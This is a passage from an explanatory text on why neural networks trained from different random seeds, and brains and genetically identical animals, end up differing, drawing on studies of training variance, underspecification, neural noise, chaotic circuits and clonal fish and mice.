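Training runs of the same recipe often share their broad behaviour but differ in the details, as the simulated societies did. A network's average performance can be easy to forecast even when its answer to a particular question is not, mainly because independent chance differences partly cancel when added together.

Suppose each of n hidden units contributes an independent random amount with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The sum has mean n and standard deviation √n, so its relative fluctuation is 1/√n. That is 10 per cent for 100 units and 1 per cent for 10,000.

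### Infinitely wide networks

In a network that has not yet trained, the units' contributions are as likely to be negative as positive. Their mean is zero, so the output does not settle on any value as the network gets wider. Theorists often scale it like this:

f(x) = (1/√n) × [a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x) + … + aₙσ(wₙx)]

Dividing by √n keeps the typical size of the output the same at every width. Each seed still gives a different f, and in a very wide network the outputs from many seeds follow a bell curve.

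When a training step changes a network's output for one input, it also changes the output for others, and the ratio between these changes depends on a sum over all the weights. In the limit of infinite width, this ratio is the same for every seed and stays constant during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used this to derive the distribution of trained networks in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*.

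The result is short if there is only one training example, x₁, with correct output y:

finished f(x) = starting f(x) + r × (y − starting f(x₁))

Training moves the output for x₁ to y, and it moves the output for x by r times as much. If the two starting outputs have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation c, the final output for x has mean ry and variance 1 − 2rc + r². The table uses y = 1 and made-up values of c and r.

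| Input | c | r | Mean finished output | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training example itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A very similar input | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| A somewhat similar input | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| An unrelated input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All runs give the same output on the training example, but their outputs differ more on inputs that resemble it less. With many training examples, the calculation needs matrices, but the outputs after training still follow a bell curve with a known mean and spread.

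The result assumes a squared-error loss and small training steps, so it does not cover the chaotic training seen at large learning rates. In this theory, each unit also changes so little during training that it learns no new feature, whereas units in real networks often specialise. Because a bell curve has only one peak, the theory cannot describe a training recipe whose runs split into successes and failures.

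Dividing the sum by n instead of √n leads to another limit, in which the units do learn features. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) studied this limit for networks with one hidden layer in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*. The randomness of the initial weights averages out, so the output changes in nearly the same way during training whatever the seed. Whether a very wide network's output still varies with the seed therefore depends on the scaling.

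### Why average loss is smooth

The loss of a language model is an average over a huge number of tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that this loss falls along smooth curves as models, data and computing power grow. When data were plentiful, each tenfold increase in the number of weights cut the loss by about 16 per cent.

There is no agreed explanation for these curves. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers one, which assumes that predicting text takes a great many separate skills and that models learn the most useful ones first. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), a model that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If α = 0.076 and the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of weights,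 this gives the fall of 16 per cent. A model may learn each skill abruptly, but each affects the total loss so little that the curve looks smooth.

The same averaging would hide differences between runs. Suppose there are 10,000 equally useful skills, and each run has an independent 50 per cent chance of acquiring each one. A run then acquires about 5,000 skills, give or take 50, so any two runs have almost the same loss even though they differ on about half of the skills. If the skills aren't independent, and one chance event affects many of them at once, the average also varies between runs, and its distribution may even be bimodal.

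### How much luck a test score contains

A test score is an average over a limited number of examples, so it can vary between runs even if no run is better than another. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) measured this effect by training 60,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with different seeds, for each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the networks classified an average of 94.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

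Jordan then split the test images into two halves to see whether the lucky runs had produced better networks. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

Jordan explains this by showing that a network's errors on different images are almost independent. For example, 36.2 per cent of the runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 22.0 per cent of the runs (0.362 × 0.607) would classify both correctly, and 21.8 per cent did.

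Let ε₁ be the share of runs that get the first image wrong, ε₂ the share that get the second wrong, and so on. With independent errors, the variance of the score on n images is

(1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + ε₂(1 − ε₂) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)].

For the 10,000 test images, this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the measured 0.149. The sum in brackets must therefore be about 210. A simplified test set with the same totals would consist of:

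| Images | Chance that a run gets each one wrong | Average number of errors | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | 50% | 420 | 210 |
| 138 | 100% | 138 | 0 |
| 9,022 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A run makes 558 errors on average, for an accuracy of 94.42 per cent. The standard deviation is √210, or about 14.5 errors, and all of this variation comes from the 840 images that some runs classify correctly and others don't.

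A larger test set would average out most of this variation. Jordan estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the variance would be about 20 times smaller, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. In this case, retraining many times and keeping the network with the best score would therefore hardly improve accuracy on new images.

This holds only if training is long enough. After only four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, while independent errors would have produced 0.22. Most of the variance at that stage reflected real differences in quality between networks. Once networks have trained properly, further training seems to change the spread very little. Summers and Dinneen found similar variation in accuracy for CIFAR-10 runs of 50 to 2,000 passes.

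Jordan also found real differences in quality between runs when the learning rate was high enough to reduce accuracy, and when the test data differed from the training data. Training BERT-large further on a new task was another exception, although the smaller BERT-base showed little real variation. For BERT-large, it makes sense to run the training several times and keep the best network.

### When the size of the starting weights stops mattering

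Averages are also stable only for a given recipe and a given way of drawing the starting weights. Das and colleagues, whose nine-layer image classifier kept or lost the effect of the size of its starting weights depending on the recipe, propose a measure of how quickly plain gradient descent erases it:

(η₁² + η₂² + …)/b

Here η₁, η₂ and so on are the learning rates of successive steps, and b is the number of examples in a batch. Larger batches also mean fewer steps per pass, so for a fixed number of passes, the measure is proportional to the square of the learning rate divided by the square of the batch size.

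The table applies this to their results for 300 passes through the data. The last column is the difference in average accuracy between the best and worst sizes of starting weights.

| Batch size | Initial learning rate | Measure, relative to the first row | Difference in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 1 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 64 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 100 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 6,400 | 9.7 |
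| 128 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 640,000 | 4.5 |

Recipes with similar values of the measure left similar differences, even though their batch sizes and learning rates differed. This also explains why longer training helped so little, because going from 300 to 5,000 passes multiplies the measure by only 17, while a tenfold increase in the learning rate multiplies it by 100. The match is approximate, and a penalty on large weights or a method such as Adam erases the effect at a different speed.

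### Equal scores, different answers

Two networks' accuracies only loosely limit their churn, the share of images on which they disagree. If both classify 94.42 per cent of images correctly, their churn could be anywhere from zero, if they make exactly the same errors, to 11.2 per cent, if they misclassify entirely different images.

We can use Jordan's figures to calculate where his networks lie between these extremes. The chance that exactly one of two runs gets an image right is 2ε(1 − ε), so the expected number of such images out of 10,000 is 2 × 210 = 420. Each network is right on about 210 images that the other gets wrong. These differences nearly cancel, so the two scores typically differ by about 20 images.

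Runs disagree more on harder tasks. In the experiments of Summers and Dinneen and of Zhuang and colleagues, the disagreement rate rose from below 1 per cent on handwritten digits to about 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 15 per cent on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 rate is close to those networks' error rate of about 10 per cent. Jordan cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues (2021) that disagreement and error rates are often approximately equal.

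This gives a shortcut for tasks with two classes. If two networks disagree in such a task, exactly one of them is wrong, so the average of 2ε(1 − ε) equals the disagreement rate. If that rate in turn equals the error rate, the variance of the score is

error rate/(2n).

With 10,000 test examples and an error rate of 5.58 per cent, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs is √(0.0558/20,000), or about 0.17 percentage points. An engineer can therefore estimate this spread from a single run, as long as training is stable and the test data resemble the training data.

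Two networks that never disagree may still differ in how confident they are. A classifier with two classes scores each class and chooses the one with the higher score, so its answer changes only when the gap between the scores changes sign. Banerjee and colleagues ask what share of the examples one would have to discard for the distribution of a network's gaps to match the average distribution over many runs. This can reveal differences that accuracy and disagreement miss. But two networks that are confident about different examples could still look alike, because the measure compares only the distributions.

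### Unfamiliar data

Differences between runs can be much larger on data unlike the training examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained the language model BERT in 100 separate runs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on sentences like those in training.

The researchers then tested whether the networks had learned to use word order. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. The networks' accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. A network can do well on ordinary examples by checking whether the two sentences share most of their words, so the training data did little to favour networks that also used word order.

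D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce networks that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they found examples in several fields. In medical imaging, for instance, networks that differed only in their seed varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on familiar ones.

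Underspecification still affects current systems. Ginjala and colleagues trained a speech recogniser from six seeds, and the results differed far more on unfamiliar recordings than on familiar ones. The network that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the others, so choosing a network by its score on familiar data would not have avoided the problem. A larger version with about eight billion weights showed a similar pattern over three seeds, with error rates differing by up to 0.06 percentage points on familiar recordings and 2.66 on unfamiliar ones.

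The limited size of the test set explains most of the spread in Jordan's experiments, but it does not explain the spread that Ginjala and colleagues found across seeds. They measured the ratio of the worst-served group's error rate to the best-served group's, and enlarged their test set of recordings of different accents from 2,333 to 8,998. If the test set's size had caused the spread, the standard deviation across seeds should have fallen by about half or more, but it fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. The networks themselves differed, although most of the variation in the ratio came from differences in overall accuracy.

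Variation in the gap between ethnic groups was less closely tied to overall accuracy. Ginjala and colleagues measured this gap as the highest group error rate minus the lowest, divided by the overall error rate. They trained nine networks, one for each combination of three seeds and three levels of audio compression. The seed accounted for 85.3 per cent of the variation in the gap, and compression for 8.3 per cent. They calculated that the gaps of two systems, each trained once, would have to differ by more than 0.30 to exceed normal variation between seeds.

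Compression rather than the seed explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the gaps between men and women and between age groups. When the training speech increased from 460 hours to 960 more varied hours, the number of comparisons in which the seed mattered more than compression fell from 23 to 6 out of 30. More data may make fairness more predictable, but training for three passes instead of one did not reduce the spread.

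An average can also hide large differences on a single kind of question. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested their Greek reasoning models on logic problems whose answer was "true", "false" or "unknown". In one case, a new seed reduced the share of true statements the model recognised from 84.7 to 17.3 per cent but hardly changed the results for the other two kinds. They think the new seed made the model more inclined to answer "unknown", and that it could still reason.

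### Language models that converge, diverge and converge again

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so two models can differ even when they rank the same token first. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured these differences between runs from the PolyPythias collection, using five seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

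For two models that give a token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

sum over all tokens of p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s)).

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If only two tokens are possible, and one model gives each 50 per cent while the other gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and 4,662 positions in a set of texts, and found four phases.

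| Training steps | Difference between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | All tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Common tokens are more likely, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Predictions begin to depend on the context |
| 2,000 onwards | Falls slowly in larger models | Predictions make better use of distant context |

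The models' loss kept falling between steps 256 and 2,000, so they became more accurate as they became less alike. To see how this can happen, suppose word A always follows one phrase and word B always follows another, and two models begin by giving each word a 50 per cent probability after both phrases. One model then learns which word follows the first phrase, and the other learns which word follows the second. Both have halved their loss, but they now make different predictions after both phrases.

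Convergence after step 2,000 was slow, but faster in larger models. The smallest models hardly converged and ended about as far apart as they had begun. As this phase began, the models became better at using earlier text, an improvement researchers associate with the attention heads that copy repeated sequences. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may make training more stable, but the timing alone does not establish that.

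By the end of training, the models agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They ended further apart on rare tokens than they were before training. Some of the early pattern may come from the learning rate, which was still rising then.

These results fit with van der Wal and colleagues' finding that training followed a very similar course across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. Around step 1,000, when the models began to answer better than chance, models trained from different seeds were diverging in their predictions of individual words. The timing of a broad improvement can therefore be predictable even while the models are learning different things.

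### Repeated training of larger language models

Individual test scores still vary noticeably in models with more than a billion weights. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Changing the starting weights or the order of the data could move accuracy on a test by 2 to 4 per cent, so he warns that an improvement of about 2 per cent at this size is often due to chance.

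Averages over several tests are steadier. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, September 2026) reports three complete training runs of a model with 3 billion weights. Each run used 21 billion tokens and had its own starting weights and data order. The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over six saved states from the second half of training.

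| Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ten tests of general ability | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Science questions from one of these tests, OpenBookQA | 32.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Average over twelve areas of grammar | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| Agreement, as in "these books" | 96.0 | 95.3 | 96.2 |
| Words such as "ever" and "any" | 58.5 | 66.1 | 66.5 |

The overall scores differed by only 0.5 points, but the scores for words such as "ever", which are normally correct only in certain contexts, differed by 8 points. This score also fluctuated a good deal within each run, so not all of the 8-point difference is a lasting effect of the seed.

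Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a model learns better if it first trains briefly on artificial sequences of brackets. Across three different seeds, the bracket training raised the average over ten tests by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but it changed the grammar average by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points. An engineer could therefore forecast the overall benefit quite well, but not whether the grammar average would improve.

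Most of the other experiments were run only once. In one longer run, a model trained first on brackets reached its best overall score at 100 billion tokens, but its grammar score fell from 79.5 to 64.4 per cent between the last two measurements. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether this drop happened by chance or is a regular effect of the training recipe.

The largest language models that have been fully trained several times, with published results, appear to have about 7 billion weights. Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of this size on 210 billion tokens each for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, changing only the starting weights. The leading commercial models are much larger, and their developers have not published comparable sets of runs, so forecasts of how much those models would vary rely on extrapolation from smaller ones.

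### Whether the same features appear inside

Networks that behave alike might still work differently inside. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curved edge in a picture or a date in a text. If the same features appear with every seed, findings about one network should also apply to others trained with the same recipe.

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski et al., 2015) compared image classifiers trained from different starting weights. Only some features appeared reliably in several networks. Groups of units in different networks often represented the same information even when their individual units did not match.

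Suppose two units in one network have the values (1, 0) for a picture of a cat and (0, 1) for a picture of a dog. In another network, the values are (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7). Neither unit in the second network responds to only one of the animals. But the second pair of points is the first pair rotated by 45 degrees and rounded, so the next layer can tell cats from dogs equally well in both networks.

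Methods that ignore such rotations tend to find strong similarities. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues compared layers by whether they represent the same inputs as similar. Their method nearly always matched a layer from one small image classifier to the corresponding layer in a network trained from different starting weights.

Single units have much less in common across runs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared language models of the same design trained with five different seeds. Only 1 to 5 per cent of the units had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same inputs. Many of the matched units had a clear function, such as responding to a particular letter or kind of context.

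Some mechanisms recur across runs more reliably than individual units do. Examples include the attention heads that copy repeated strings in the larger Pythia models and the circular arrangements of numbers in networks trained on modular addition. Both tasks strongly constrain the solution, so these mechanisms may recur more often than those for tasks that allow more varied solutions.

The tools for finding features add uncertainty. A common one is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe each internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders with different seeds on the same finished language model, which had 8 billion weights. When the list had about 131,000 features, only about 30 per cent of them appeared with both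 seeds. Because the language model was the same, the differences came entirely from the tool. When two language models seem to have different features, researchers therefore need to know how much the lists would differ for a single model.

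## What makes brains unpredictable

Engineers can retrain a network from exactly the same starting state, but biologists can't reset a brain, so they have to look for the sources of its unpredictability one at a time. They measure how randomly single cells behave and test whether circuits amplify small disturbances. They also raise genetically identical animals in matching conditions, which is the closest they can get to repeated training runs.

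### Noise in single cells

Neurons send signals as spikes, pulses of voltage that last about a millisecond. A spike travels along a nerve fibre because proteins in the cell's membrane, called ion channels, open and let charged atoms through. *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* explains that each channel is either open or closed at any moment, and that heat makes it jump between these states at random, with odds that depend on the voltage.

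Independent chance differences between channels partly cancel, as they do between the hidden units of a wide network. If each channel is open with probability 0.1, a stretch of membrane with 100 channels has 10 open, give or take 3, a fluctuation of 30 per cent. With 10,000 channels, the fluctuation is 3 per cent. Thin nerve fibres have few channels in any short stretch, so they are noisier than thick ones.

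*Noise in the nervous system* (Faisal, Selen and Wolpert, 2008) traces the effects of such noise from molecules to behaviour. In a WIRED article about the review, Zimmer (2008) writes that channels sometimes open early, late or not at all, which can weaken a spike, and sometimes open when there is no spike, which creates a false one. A series of spikes can lose more than a quarter of its information as it travels down a neuron.

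Most neurons pass signals on through synapses, where an arriving spike has some chance of releasing a small packet of a chemical that changes the next neuron's voltage. The probability of release ranges from below 0.1 to about 0.9, and at many synapses it is below one half. The size of a packet's effect also varies. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* points out that so few molecules take part in a release that their randomness does not average out.

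Averaging over many synapses reduces the noise. With a release probability of 0.3, one synapse fails 70 per cent of the time, but five synapses carrying the same spike all fail only 17 per cent of the time. Even so, synapses seem to be the main source of noise in a neuron of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The modelling study *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* ranks random input from synapses first and ion channels second.

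### How much of the variation is noise

A neuron's response to the same picture or sound often varies a great deal. Some of this variation may come from changes in the animal's alertness, its eye movements, or signals from other parts of the brain. These effects look random to an observer who can't measure their causes.

There is good evidence that neurons can be precise. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* reports that single neurons respond reliably, with timing precise to a millisecond or less, when researchers inject a varying current directly into them. The paper also argues that noise at different synapses is largely independent, so much of it should cancel in a neuron that combines many inputs.

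Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, found little noise in some neurons of living animals. They recorded from neurons that respond to a mouse's whiskers while the mouse moved its whiskers to touch things. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came within milliseconds of a touch. If spikes occurred independently at random, the variance in the number of spikes per touch would equal the mean, so a mean of 1.5 would give a variance of 1.5. The smallest possible variance for that mean is 0.25, which occurs if half the touches produce one spike and half produce two. The variance they measured was often close to the smallest possible for the mean.

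Molecular randomness is therefore well established, but how much of the variation in a neuron's output it causes depends on the neuron and on what the animal is doing. The two kinds of evidence also concern different conditions. A neuron's response varies little when a touch drives it strongly, but when the neuron is close to its firing threshold, a single synapse may determine whether it fires.

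### How balanced circuits can produce chaos

Noise in one cell matters more if the circuit around it amplifies small differences. The best-known theory of how this could happen began as an attempt to explain why neurons in the cortex usually fire irregularly. Each neuron receives thousands of inputs, and the fluctuations in their sum should be small compared with its mean, so the neuron should fire at regular intervals.

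In 1996, van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky proposed an explanation for the brain's unpredictability in *Chaos in Neuronal Networks with Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Activity*. Some inputs excite a neuron and others inhibit it. In their model, these inputs nearly cancel on average, but their fluctuations remain.

Suppose a neuron has K exciting and K inhibiting inputs, each with strength 1/√K, and each input is active with probability 0.1 in a given short interval. If the inputs are independent, their sum behaves as follows:

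| Inputs of each kind | Mean excitation | Mean inhibition | Mean of the sum | Standard deviation of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | −3.2 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −10.0 | 0 | 0.42 |

In a balanced circuit, adding inputs to each neuron increases both excitation and inhibition, but the fluctuations in their combined effect stay the same size. These fluctuations determine when each neuron fires. The circuit needs no fine adjustment to reach this state, because excess excitation also drives the inhibitory neurons harder, and they restore the balance. Similarly, dividing the output of an untrained neural network by the square root of its width keeps the output's fluctuations the same size as the network gets wider.

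Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky showed that the resulting activity is strongly chaotic even when outside input is constant. According to the Max Planck Society's *Thinking too complicated?*, a single neuron firing a fraction of a second earlier or later would send the whole network into a very different pattern. The average activity is still easy to predict because it rises in proportion to the input.

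### One extra spike

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues looked for this kind of amplification in living rats. They recorded from neurons in the whisker area of the cortex and estimated that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 additional spikes in total among the neurons it connects to. If the neuron had 1,500 connections, the extra spike would make any given target fire less than 2 per cent of the time.

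If each of the 28 spikes caused 28 more, there would be almost 22,000 after three rounds. This growth can't continue, because neurons share targets and inhibition limits the total, but it shows how quickly a disturbance could spread. London and colleagues calculated that such amplification alone makes a neuron's voltage vary by a few millivolts, and that this variation carries no information.

London and colleagues concluded that the brain must compute in a way that tolerates the noise. It could use the number of spikes over a period instead of their exact timing, or rely on large, fast events that stand out from the noise. They found that such events were very rare in their recordings, which favours the use of spike counts. Five years later, Hires and colleagues measured responses to touch, also in the whisker area, and showed that precise timing is possible there, at least when a strong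 signal arrives from outside.

Other experiments confirm that a single neuron can affect behaviour. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* cites work in which rodents could detect the stimulation of one neuron in the whisker area. But the neuron fired a rapid series of spikes, a much larger disturbance than a single spike.

### Irregular without being chaotic

A circuit's activity can be irregular without being chaotic. In 2008, Jahnke, Memmesheimer and Timme analysed model networks in which they could follow the time of every spike. The activity looked just as disordered as in a chaotic network, but small shifts in the timing of spikes died out, so two patterns of activity that were similar enough at the start became more alike. A precise enough measurement of such a network would allow a long forecast.

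Their proof covers networks whose neurons only inhibit one another, while the cortex also has excitatory connections. The Max Planck Society quotes Timme as saying that the conditions for predictable activity still need closer study. But the result removes a common argument for chaos, because recordings of irregular spikes could come from either a chaotic or a stable network.

Researchers can use a simulation to run the same brain circuit repeatedly from almost the same state. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* describes a simulation of a small piece of rat cortex in which random release of neurotransmitter at synapses made the activity in repeated runs diverge rapidly. When the simulated cortex received signals like those from the senses, however, the spikes in different runs briefly lined up again to within milliseconds. If living cortex works like this, its activity is hard to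 predict without outside input and becomes much easier to predict when input arrives.

The test is impossible in a living brain. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, makes this point about a related idea, the critical brain hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that the brain keeps itself at the boundary between order, where activity locks into something like a seizure, and disorder, where signals have no lasting effect. Researchers have to look for indirect signs instead, such as small bursts of activity being far more common than large ones. According to the essay, the evidence supports the hypothesis but is far from definitive.

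The experts responding to the essay disagree about how close the brain is to this boundary. Kanaka Rajan, who has built chaotic models of the brain, writes that circuits can reduce their own chaos when an animal attends to a faint signal. Another respondent expects sensory areas to be closer to the boundary than areas deeper in the brain.

In RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024), the neuroscientist Taro Toyoizumi says that whether brains are chaotic "is still a debate", although disturbing one neuron has produced signs of a butterfly effect. He and Yu Terada built a chaotic network that uses visual and auditory input to estimate an object's location. Which neuron fires at a given moment is unpredictable, but over time how often each neuron fires roughly reflects the probability that the object is at the location that neuron represents. As with the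 two-valley rule at a learning rate of 2, the long-run frequencies are stable even though the individual steps are chaotic.

### A reliable order with unreliable timing

An animal doesn't behave exactly the same way each time it repeats a task, and noise in its neural circuits may be one reason. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (Mazzucato, 2022) discusses rats that had to put their noses into a port and wait for a tone. They got a large drink of water if they waited long enough and a small one if they left early. The rats performed the same actions in the same order each time, but their waiting times varied widely.

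Activity in a part of the brain that plans movements showed a similar pattern. Groups of neurons fired at a steady rate for a few tenths of a second to a few seconds, then switched to another combination. These combinations came in a reliable order but varied in duration, and particular combinations regularly came just before particular actions.

According to Mazzucato, each combination is an attractor that holds the activity only until noise pushes it out. If, for example, the chance of leaving is 10 per cent in every tenth of a second, the average stay is one second, but 35 per cent of stays last longer than that and 12 per cent last more than two seconds. A rat that has already waited for a second is no closer to leaving than one that has just begun waiting. Someone who understood this circuit perfectly could predict the rat's next action and the distribution of waiting times, but not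 the length of a particular wait.

The real waiting times have the long tail that this explanation predicts. But Mazzucato defines random variation as variation that readily measurable variables don't explain, so some of it may have causes that nobody has measured yet.

### Raising the same fish many times

Some animals are consistently bolder or more active than others, which noise during a single task cannot explain. To study these lasting differences without genetic variation, biologists use the Amazon molly, a small fish whose females produce genetically identical daughters.

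In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) studied newborn fish whose mothers were sisters from one brood. They isolated 31 fish directly after birth, 31 after a week in a group and 32 after four weeks in a group. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers gave each one four five-minute tests and measured how far it swam in each.

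Their measure of individuality is repeatability, the share of the total variation that comes from lasting differences between animals:

repeatability = variance between animals / (variance between animals + variance within an animal)

Repeatability is the correlation to expect between two measurements of the same animal. Among fish isolated from birth, it was roughly 0.3. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so one measurement of a fish explains about 9 per cent of the variation in the next. The differences between fish were real, but they gave only a weak forecast for a single occasion.

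Growing up with others did not detectably change the size of this variation. The clonal fish also varied about as much as a related species whose members differ genetically, so being genetically identical did not make them noticeably more alike.

The conditions were not quite identical. Water passed between the compartments through a sponge, so the fish could smell their neighbours, and the temperature could vary by up to one degree. The food may have been unevenly spread. Bierbach and colleagues also could not rule out differences in what the mothers passed on to their young, or in epigenetic marks, which are chemical changes that affect a gene's activity without altering its sequence.

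Bierbach and colleagues tested the fish at seven weeks, so they could not tell when the differences began. To find out, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues moved 26 newborn fish into separate, identical tanks and photographed each one every three seconds, for 11 hours a day, over ten weeks (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, 2022). They collected more than 900,000 pictures per fish.

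The fish already differed strongly from one another on the first day. The repeatability of swimming speed from hour to hour was 0.65 (plausible range 0.48 to 0.80). This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.3, because measurements an hour apart are likely to be more alike than measurements two days apart. Neither a fish's size nor its mother's identity explained the differences.

The differences between the fish grew steadily over the ten weeks. A fish that swam faster than others in its first week tended to do so in its tenth, but behaviour in the later weeks predicted behaviour several weeks ahead better than behaviour in the early weeks did. Forecasts of the Pólya urn improve in the same way. Laskowski and colleagues consider this gradual widening typical of feedback, in which an animal's behaviour affects its experience, which then affects its later behaviour. But the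 widening does not prove feedback, because a difference that existed before birth might also take weeks to appear fully.

The fish already differed strongly on day one, which suggests that much of their individuality began before birth. One possible cause is developmental noise, which is chance variation in growth that neither genes nor the measured environment explains. The mothers may also have given their embryos different amounts of hormones or nutrients, and epigenetic marks may have differed. Some differences could also have arisen in the few hours between a fish's birth and its move to the tank, which the researchers could not control.

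Similar unexplained variation occurs in mammals. *What makes each of us unique?* (Leao, Duque and Dietrich, 2024) describes more than two decades of experiments by Klaus Gärtner, who split early embryos in half and had different surrogate mothers carry them. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the variance in body weight came from neither genes nor shared environment.

### Mice in one enclosure

Freund and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice*, looked for the effects of experience after birth. They kept 40 mice in one large, varied enclosure for three months and used electronic tags to record where each one went. To measure how widely a mouse roamed, they calculated the entropy of its whereabouts:

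entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of time it spent in each place. A mouse that divides its time equally among four places has an entropy of 2 bits. If it spends 85 per cent of its time in one place and 5 per cent in each of the others, the figure is about 0.85, and if it never leaves one place, the figure is zero.

The mice became less alike in how they roamed. They also differed in how many new neurons had formed in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. According to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, roaming explained 20 per cent of the variance in the number of new neurons. This is a correlation, so roaming may have promoted the growth of neurons, new neurons may have encouraged roaming, or something else may have affected both.

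The control group was too small to show whether the enclosure had increased the differences. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 40 mice in a large enclosure and 40 in ordinary cages, five to a cage. After 105 days, the mice in the large enclosure varied more in how many new neurons survived, in how they explored and in the thickness of one area of the cortex. They did not vary more in body weight, brain weight, the size of the hippocampus or any measure of metabolism.

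This pattern suggests that the enclosure affected particular brain processes rather than making the animals more variable in every way. But Körholz and colleagues measured 28 traits, and at the usual significance threshold we would expect one or two to show a difference by chance. The number of new neurons was not significantly related to any of the behaviours they tested, so the experiment does not show that new neurons caused the differences in exploration.

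The mice's environments differed in ways nobody controlled. The mice in the large enclosure lived as one group, and some may have dominated others. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* reports that genetically identical mice also diverged in a different shared enclosure, and its title names social contact as a cause. The fish showed no sign of this effect, so the importance of social contact may depend on the species or on how long the animals live together.

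The mice were also already five weeks old when the experiment of Körholz and colleagues began. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* finds that differences in how mouse mothers care for their young are associated with differences in the offspring's behaviour and formation of new neurons, even when the animals are almost genetically identical. Because the researchers assigned mice to the two kinds of housing at random, maternal care alone is unlikely to explain why the mice in the enclosure varied more. But it may have caused small early differences that grew while the mice lived there.

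A later experiment followed 38 mice in a similar enclosure for 12 weeks, and the differences between them grew. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* compares 15 that kept roaming widely with 15 that roamed less over time. The researchers left out the other eight to sharpen the contrast, so the two groups do not show that mice come in two distinct types.

### Wiring and preference in flies

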